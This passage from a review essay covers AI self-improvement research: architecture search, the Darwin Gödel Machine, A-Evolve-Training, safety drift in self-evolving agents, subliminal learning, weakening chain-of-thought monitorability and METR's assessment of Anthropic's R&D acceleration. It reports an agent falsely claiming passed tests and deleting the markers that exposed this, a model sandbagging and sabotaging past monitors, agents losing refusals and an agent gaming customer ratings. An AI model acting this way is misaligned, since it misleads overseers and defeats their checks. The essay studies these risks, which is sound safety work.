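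They measured this sharpness for 24 designs and found a correlation of 0.87 with test error. This doesn't prove that sharpness caused the errors, but stopping the search as soon as sharpness rose too far reduced the average test error on CIFAR-10 from 4.7% to 3.1% in one search space and from 7.0% to 4.2% in the one with noise. The validation error was still improving, so they could not have used it as the stopping signal.

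### Random search as a competitor

Comparing a search method with random selection is a simple way to check whether the method adds anything. Zela and colleagues cite several researchers who found DARTS no better than random search in some cases. When Zela and colleagues tested DARTS on their own space of 81 designs, a random search with shared weights did better.

*On the Security Risks of AutoML* (2021) reports results more favourable to search. A random design classified 96.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a design found by DARTS classified 97.0%. On ImageNet32, a harder dataset, the scores were 72.2% and 76.6%. Part of the success of architecture search therefore came from people choosing a search space full of good designs, but the search could still improve accuracy.

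Early publications made that contribution hard to measure. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that nobody could exactly reproduce any of the recent methods they examined. Most of the papers they reviewed reported only the best design found, presumably from a single search.

Accuracy also doesn't measure security. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* compared designs found by automated search with designs made by people to see how vulnerable each group was to attack. All 17 designs had between 95.1% and 97.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a search that measures only accuracy would have almost no basis for rejecting one that an attacker could easily fool.

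### Language models as the searchers

These methods could only combine operations that people had listed in advance. A language model can propose changes to any part of a program, which makes the search space far larger. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, a language model edits a program and an automatic evaluator scores the result. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) note that AlphaEvolve has produced scheduling methods, low-level code for hardware and a faster algorithm for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in neural networks.

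Chen and colleagues point out that such algorithms can feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. This feedback is indirect. If a better algorithm made training 5% cheaper, a company could afford about 5% more training runs, but the language model that proposes the next algorithm would not become more capable.

Speeding up a calculation suits this approach because a computer can check the answer and measure how long the calculation took. Finding a better way to train a model is harder. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading agents struggled to reproduce known improvements to the training of a small language model, even with detailed hints. Agents have improved since then, but the problem is easier with small models because a failed experiment takes only minutes.

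### Four rounds of A-Evolve-Training

Shi and colleagues at Amazon gave the A-Evolve-Training system checked training code and a much larger base model from Nvidia. The system's job was post-training, the stage after pretraining. It entered the resulting model in a public competition on logic puzzles.

Each round used eight identical agents. One reran the standard recipe to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as changes to the mix of training data. Another agent then studied a summary of the results and rewrote the search instructions for the next round.

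Every run started from the same base model and code, which kept the results comparable. Each round's instructions included useful settings from the previous round. In an earlier version, specialised agents built on one another's unfinished work, like a human research team. That version failed because unnoticed variations accumulated along with the intended changes.

| Round | Internal score | Public leaderboard score |
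|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents raised the internal score mainly by improving on equation puzzles, where the score rose from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely changed. When they gave those puzzles less weight in training, the internal equation score fell, but the leaderboard score didn't. The goal in round 4 was therefore to raise the leaderboard score, even if the internal score fell.

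Shi and colleagues regard this change of strategy as a discovery by the system. But people had already given it permanent rules to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and any gap between the two scores as a warning. The system did discover which puzzles caused the gap and what to do about them, but the idea of distrusting its own measure came from those rules.

The final score ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries. It was six points higher than the starting recipe's score, a gain that Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* calls modest. The last two rounds added one point each, when the system was already discounting small internal gains because of random variation. Shi and colleagues ran the campaign only once. They also used the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but had no human results for comparison, so those runs show only that it can operate at that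 scale.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating ever better AI by itself is "nonsense". In his view, a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. A loop can produce better models without doing either if people supply what is missing. In this case, people supplied the hardware, base model, training code, puzzles and permanent rules.

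Results from a broader test of post-training are much weaker. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports how well AI agents trained four small base models for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. On average, the base models solved 1.7% of the problems, the best set of agent-trained models solved 3.3%, and the developers' own finished versions solved 29.2%. Agents using AutoTrainess, a set-up meant to help them with this work, did no better than 3.3%. A-Evolve-Training may have done well partly because it had weeks of computing time and targeted one narrow family of puzzles.

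### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests on coding tasks. Their system repeats three steps:

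1. It picks a parent from its archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies records of its own attempts at the tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

Only the harness, the code around the language model, changed between agents, and the model itself was always Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After 80 repetitions, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real Python projects, while the starting agent solved 20%. The best agent could edit individual passages instead of replacing whole files, and it made several attempts at a task, from which another model chose the best.

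Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. Polyglot is a second benchmark, with tasks in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive: newest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

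The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench. A version in which the starting agent made every change gained 19, even though it could not become better at improving itself. The 11-point difference is the best evidence in the experiment for recursion, but it comes from one run of each version, so chance may explain some of it. Improved agents were also less likely to break the agents they created. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every change.

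The archive mattered even more. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored below their own parents. A system that always built on its latest version or its highest scorer would have been less likely to find that path.

Some of the improvements carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. But the agent developed on Polyglot gained only a little over one point with each of two other models. How much a harness helps therefore depends partly on the model it uses.

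### Removing the evidence instead of the fault

The language model sometimes wrote that it had run and passed a test when it hadn't run anything. Zhang and colleagues set up a separate search for agents that didn't do this. Their code added markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool's output, and the agent lost points. The highest possible score was 2.

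One agent scored 1.67 by detecting invented results and removing them. Another scored 2 after only two changes to its code, because it had deleted the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could no longer copy the markers, so the checker detected no invented results, even though the model still produced them.

This is reward hacking through code changes instead of training. The researchers could find it by reading the changes because the archive kept a record of every version. A search with millions of versions would produce far too many changes for people to read.

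### Why the best of many versions looks too good

Searches like these test many versions and report the best. Suppose a company creates 20 versions of its software agent, each able to repair half of all faulty programs, and tests them all on the same 100 programs. Their scores will vary around 50% by chance, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The best score will be about 59% on average, so the company will seem to have gained nine points even though no version is better than the others.

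Testing the winner on 100 new programs would bring its expected score back to 50%. A larger benchmark also helps, because with 1,000 programs the best of 20 equal versions would score about 53%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot results show a gap of this kind. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both, so the 50 tasks weren't generally easier. The gain was about seven points smaller on the full benchmark, and a score based on 50 tasks can easily be off by that much by chance.

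The evidence for the SWE-bench gain is stronger. Promising agents were tested on 200 tasks, so the typical chance error is about 3.5 points, far less than the 30-point gain. The search reused those tasks, so 30 points may overstate the improvement. The improvement was still real, since the resulting agent also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, which it had never been tested on during the search, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

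Repeating a test can correct for lucky runs, but not for a version that happens to suit the chosen tasks. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a search that retested the harness after each round, with four new runs on each of 48 development tasks. In the first three rounds, the average rose from 15.6% to 20.4%, 22.1% and 22.5%. The system rejected both proposed changes in each of the next two rounds. Of the ten changes it kept over 13 rounds, only four proved essential when the researchers removed parts of the harness. Because the tasks stayed the same, a separate set would still be needed to show how well the final harness worked in general.

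A-Evolve-Training has a related problem because it used the public leaderboard in every round. The leaderboard was outside the training data, but it influenced which changes the system tried next. Liu and colleagues followed a safer procedure with DARTS, using validation data to choose among the results of four searches and keeping the test images for the end.

### Improving the product or the improver

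An automated search can produce a better product every time without changing anything that helps to make the next one.

| System | What it improved | What carried over into later searching |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS | The design of a network | Nothing: people wrote the search method |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms and code | Indirect gains, when its code makes AI development cheaper |
| A-Evolve-Training | A model's post-training | The recipe and search instructions, but not the trained model |
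| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code | The agent's code, but not the language model or the rules for choosing parents |
| Hyperagents | An agent's code and its method of improvement | Both |

DARTS improved only the model design it was searching for. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved part of the system that made the improvements, and A-Evolve-Training improved its search instructions within rules that people had fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the earlier Gödel Agent could also edit its own method of improvement, as Hyperagents can.

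The agent that solves the most tasks doesn't always produce the best offspring. Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks but its offspring solve only 45%, while agent B solves 40% and its offspring solve 60%. Agent A is better for repairing software today, but agent B is better for producing new agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants.

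Pu and colleagues propose testing whether a new method of improvement is better than the old one by running both from the same starting point with equal budgets. They find that existing studies of such methods focus on gains in ability and rarely also check whether the system stayed safe and under control.

### Safety decline in self-evolving agents

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how safety changed when agents improved at ordinary tasks. It tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps it follows).

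In the memory experiment, a coding agent whose weights stayed fixed worked through three rounds of SWE-bench tasks and wrote down strategies that had helped. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before it had these notes to 54.4% with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In the workflow experiment, an automatic search looked for the arrangement of steps that solved the most programming problems. It settled on three separate attempts followed by a step that chose among them. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to prefer detailed answers, which is sensible for an ordinary problem, but for a request to write malicious software, it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

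Shao and colleagues tested models from Absolute Zero, the self-play system that set its own programming puzzles, and found that all of them had become less safe, even though the puzzles contained nothing openly harmful. Measurements every ten steps during 200 steps of training showed that safety declined steadily as the weights changed, which fits the definition of drift.

Changes in an agent's memory could suddenly make it unsafe. In one simulation, a customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. After it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. Testing the agent only before release would have missed the problem.

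The before-and-after comparisons don't show that self-improvement caused the decline in safety. Notes about coding might weaken an agent's refusals even if a person had written them, and Pu and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary further training on harmless data can also weaken safety. In the tool experiments, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases where they had made a tool for one task and could reuse it in a riskier one. That is a serious weakness, but it isn't evidence that safety declined.

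Simple remedies recovered part of the lost safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as reference material instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below its original level.

A company could also include safety in the score used to choose which versions to keep. The search would then favour versions that behave safely, but also versions that game the safety test. In their search for agents that didn't invent results, Zhang and colleagues saw more gaming when the agents could read the checking code.

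## Evidence on whether people can still inspect self-improved systems

A company can reverse a decline in safety only if someone notices it. People can check an AI system by examining its training data, the reasoning it writes down, the code it produces and its behaviour in tests. Recent research has found weaknesses in all four methods, although some inspection tools are improving.

### Training data that hide a trait

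In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
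2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often chooses the owl, although anyone reading its training data would see only numbers.

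Cloud and colleagues concluded that this works only if the two models start from the same base model. One proposed explanation is that raising the probability of the word "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. A teacher that prefers owls then writes those numbers more often, and a student with the same internal links picks up the preference as it learns the numbers. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models. A company that trained each version of its software agent from one base model would meet the condition of a shared base model.

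The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Every training example began with an instruction that called the model "ChatGPT". When a question about animals came with the same instruction, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. When the instruction called the model "Qwen", only 0.9% did, compared with 8.9% before training. A company that tested the student with only the "Qwen" instruction would have missed the preference.

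The two teams disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found no transfer when training changed all the weights, so they called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues got a similar result with 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 87% of the time when trained with the smallest add-on, but only 3% of the time when all its weights were trained. But with 500,000 lists, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly.

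*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also found strong transfer in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model both teams used most, but Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1. In both teams' number experiments, the students learned only from the teacher's output, so the results don't show how well a trait would survive if that output were mixed with other data.

A variant called phantom transfer uses more realistic data. The teacher model has a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, and answers ordinary requests. Filters then remove answers that mention the subject, and an AI judge that has been told the subject checks for subtler hints. Draganov and colleagues found that student models still acquired the preference, even when they came from a different model family. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found faint traces in the remaining text, which people and AI judges could often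 recognise.

Most of these studies concern simple preferences, such as a favourite animal or religion. A tendency to resist oversight would matter far more, but Feng and colleagues consider it an open question which complex behaviours can spread this way.

### Written reasoning that reveals less

Leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Companies use automated monitors to search this text for signs of misbehaviour.

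OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, so it suggested the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

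OpenAI emphasises that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's system card, a technical report on its safety, also reports a decline in monitorability on the standard tests. Some of those tests put no pressure on the model to hide anything. The card calls the decline "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

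OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, Astra's lower monitorability makes that result harder to interpret. For example, if an older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80 cases, a newer model with 40 flags may have misbehaved 50 times at the same detection rate, or 100 times at half that rate.

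The cause of the decline is unclear. An earlier OpenAI article, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, described this limitation as reassuring. The news site Forkast reports that a measure of models' control over their chains of thought rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. It also says that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that makes the model's internal processing harder to read. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this design, so its link to the decline remains uncertain.

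Training pressure on a model's reasoning text can make the text less informative, so OpenAI tries to keep the automated graders used in reinforcement learning from seeing it. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders did see it during part of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not made the models' reasoning harder to monitor, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. In a self-improvement loop, an agent that set up training runs could repeat this mistake unless someone checked what the graders could see.

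### More code than people can read

People can read code even when they can't interpret a model's weights, but reading it takes time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer.

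The average number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of code changes with... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
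| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the growth in code that people did not review, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes the company made at first, it later made about 310. People left about 11 of the first 100 unreviewed, compared with about 99 of the later 310. The number of changes that reviewers commented on also rose, from about 39 to about 65, but more slowly than the total.

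The company didn't see a sudden fall in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes received slightly more human comments than similar changes by the same developer. He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unusually large AI budgets, so its experience may not be typical.

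The pattern extends beyond one company. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most changes made by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew. The paper also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

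Relying on AI may also make people worse at checking its work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who had AI help were less able to understand the concepts, read the code and find faults in it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require people to read every line. Independent auditors would select important pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If no one on the team could explain a key part, the company would have to stop work on it and hold back any release that depended on it until someone could. The team would not have to explain why a model's weights produce a particular behaviour, because that is often impossible with current science.

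A small sample can reveal a widespread problem but can easily miss a rare one. If 1% of a company's projects contained a serious flaw and auditors examined 50 of them, they would have about a 60% chance of choosing none of the flawed ones.

### Tests that miss what happens in use

People can test a model's behaviour without reading its code or reasoning, but the tests have to resemble the work it will later do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

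A test can also mislead if the model can tell it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate will be 0.2%. If the next version recognises 95%, the measured rate will fall to 0.1%, and the model will seem twice as safe even though its behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed.

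Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but this check becomes weaker as the reasoning becomes less informative. They can also build tests from real tasks, which leaves fewer clues that the model is being tested.

A model could also hide its abilities. Astra did this undetected in OpenAI's tests, but the company had pushed it to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show how the model tends to behave. The ability matters for any gate that depends on capability, because a model that did badly on purpose could pass as too weak to need close supervision and then help to train its successor.

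### Better tools for inspection

Some hidden traits are too faint to see in a single answer but can show up in an average over thousands. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, used a program that turns the meaning of a text into a list of numbers. For each request, they compared the teacher's answer with an unbiased model's, averaged the differences over the dataset, and looked for the topic words closest to the result.

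When the researchers had an unbiased version of the teacher, a word related to the hidden preference was among the 20 closest words for 97% of the datasets. The method wrongly pointed to other preferences in 7% of comparisons. When they didn't know which model was the teacher, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method often found only a general category, such as religion instead of Catholicism, and it couldn't distinguish data that favoured a subject from data that opposed it. Every dataset came entirely from a biased teacher, which probably made the preference easier to find.

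A company that trained a successor on its own model's output would know which model was the teacher, but it might not have an unbiased version of it for comparison. In the experiments, the teacher's preference came from an instruction that researchers could remove. A trait acquired in earlier rounds of self-improvement would be in the weights, so the company would need an older version from before the trait appeared.

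Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Nief and colleagues used it to find where subliminal learning takes effect. They activated the trained add-on at some words in the model's instructions and not at others. Most of the learned preference for cats or eagles remained when the add-on was active only at the word "Qwen", but it largely disappeared when the add-on was active everywhere else. Researchers can therefore trace a trait to a small part of a model's processing, although in this study they already knew which trait to look for.

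Jürß and Liò also cite a method by Mengru Wang and colleagues that feeds a summary of a candidate dataset into a model's internal processing to predict unintended behaviour before training. In a self-improvement loop, a company could use such a tool to reject harmful data before the next model learned from it.

The monitorability of written reasoning is becoming easier to measure, even if it isn't improving. OpenAI has published many of its monitorability tests, along with results for several older models. Other companies can now run the same tests, which would help show whether Astra is an exception or part of a wider trend.

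### What self-improvement adds

Most of these losses don't require self-improvement. Companies already train models on other models' output, and the developers He and colleagues studied were building ordinary business software. OpenAI's account doesn't show that self-improvement reduced Astra's monitorability. More capable models, new designs and heavier use of AI could cause similar problems even if people still made every decision about the next model.

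A self-improvement loop could make the same problems accumulate. A student that acquires a hidden trait can become the next teacher, and code that no one has read may run the next model's training or tests. A company that selects versions by score and speed may favour models with less readable reasoning, unless it also measures readability and considers it when choosing.

Pu and colleagues warn that a system that can change how it improves might also alter the procedures for auditing changes or restoring an earlier version. The agent that deleted the markers used to detect its invented test results interfered with auditing on a small scale.

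A company could preserve the means of inspection by keeping its monitors, records and older versions of the system where the system can't edit them. But a protected monitor is of little use if the reasoning it reads no longer shows what the model is doing.

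## Observations of AI doing AI research

The urgency of these inspection problems depends on how much AI research AI systems already do and how much this speeds up the research. A few companies hold most of the evidence. Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence beyond what those companies chose to publish about themselves.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is based on unusually wide access to the company's data. It covers whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, how much of the speed-up AI caused, and whether anything is likely to stop it.

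METR's work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, reports thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

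Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information. METR also relied on two Anthropic researchers to collect data and do some of the analysis. They probably knew the subject better than anyone else, but they worked for the company METR was assessing.

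### An index that rises twice as fast

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Suppose a company's best model used to gain 10 points a year on such an index. At 1.9 times that rate, it would gain 19 points a year. Given the interval, the true gain could plausibly be from 15 to 28 points.

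The result also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across the methods METR tried, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for a model called Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi concedes that with public models alone, one could have argued that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anyone who tracks only public models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

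When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR sees two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate its progress at the time, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it is. In the example, if the old pace was 13.6 points a year instead of 10, a gain of 19 points is only 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

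Allowing for these doubts, most of the METR staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. This estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, describe these as tasks that a program or a language model can grade, as opposed to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define.

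METR lists reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and an index of gradable tasks may rise faster than general usefulness. But some growth rates have increased again recently, and the index has at times risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

The finding carries more weight because METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, given that improvements get harder to find and progress has depended on ever more compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi.

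### How much of the speed-up AI caused

Companies can make faster progress without help from AI, most obviously by training with more compute. METR is confident that compute didn't cause Anthropic's faster progress, because the company's training compute had not started growing faster. Other explanations are still possible, such as more researchers or better ideas from existing researchers.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It calls this share very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

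The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, AI would account for 8 of the 10 extra points and other changes for the other 2. Without AI, the models would gain 12 points a year, so AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (20 ÷ 12).

Informal polls of Anthropic's staff are consistent with a doubling but can't establish one. In the polls, conducted on the company's messaging system, users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company.

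A trial in which some teams worked without AI would give much firmer evidence, but it would slow down a company that is racing its competitors. Without such a trial, METR estimated AI's share largely by ruling out other causes, so its estimate is too high if it missed one.

### What AI can't yet do alone

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working entirely on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

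A company can therefore double its pace while people still make the main decisions. This is Jack Clark's "prosaic" version of recursive self-improvement, and it is enough to support the argument from speed.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. It found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, so it concludes there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

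The finding is relevant to the dispute about whether a shortage of chips would hold AI researchers back, but it can't settle that dispute. METR isn't confident in its assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. A bottleneck could also appear soon after a year without one. In the growth model, a company can double its pace once and then stay at that pace if the feedback is too weak to sustain the acceleration.

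### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on missing evidence.

The public version therefore relies mainly on the benchmark index, which isn't the evidence that most persuaded METR. Even the researchers who saw all the evidence found much of the hidden part ambiguous. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

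In his statement, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the information is commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too. The second reason is plausible, because a method that made one company twice as fast would be valuable to all its rivals. But it also means the evidence becomes harder to publish as the acceleration becomes more serious.

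Anthropic could have commercial reasons both to emphasize rapid progress and to play it down. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Investors might welcome news of rapid progress, while regulators might take it as a reason to intervene. An outside assessor without a financial stake helps with this problem, but a second team with the same data could also have tested METR's reasoning.

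### Anthropic's own reports and its threshold

METR's November publication also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. METR (2026) had already criticized the February edition, concluding that the section on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. The February report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

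Anthropic's August report, which covers February to July 2026, kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One reason is that Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become too easy. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test can't measure how much better the next model is.

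According to the public version, AI had sped up Anthropic's research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2 and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. However, the private version also stated that the company's overall speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of 2.

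METR did its own calculation with the private figures, and one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time. The public statement could be true and still mislead, because a reader can't tell whether "not yet 2" means 1.2 or 1.97.

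Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That report and METR's finding six weeks later can both be right, despite the apparent contradiction, because successive estimates covered more of the recent, faster period. thezvi puts the September card's estimate at 1.5 or more, the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR estimated 1.9 with still newer models. METR's interval also includes values well below 2.

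The word "sustained" also matters. If a company's pace doubled in July from 10 to 20 index points a year, its best model would be less than two points above the old trend by September, a gap that one unusually good model could also explain. By the end of the year, the gap would be about five points, which is harder to attribute to luck.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, said that, on her own reading of METR's report and the policy, the company appeared to have already crossed it. In its August report, Anthropic had put the speed-up below 2x.

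Part of the disagreement may be over whether the threshold applies to the company's total pace or only to the effect of AI. A doubling of the total pace from any cause would reach the first threshold. For the effect of AI alone, METR's central figures give the 1.7 of the earlier example, which is short of 2. Both measures are uncertain enough that the true value could easily be on the other side of the threshold. A policy that depends on such a number needs a rule for what to do when the measurement is too uncertain to show whether the company has crossed the threshold.

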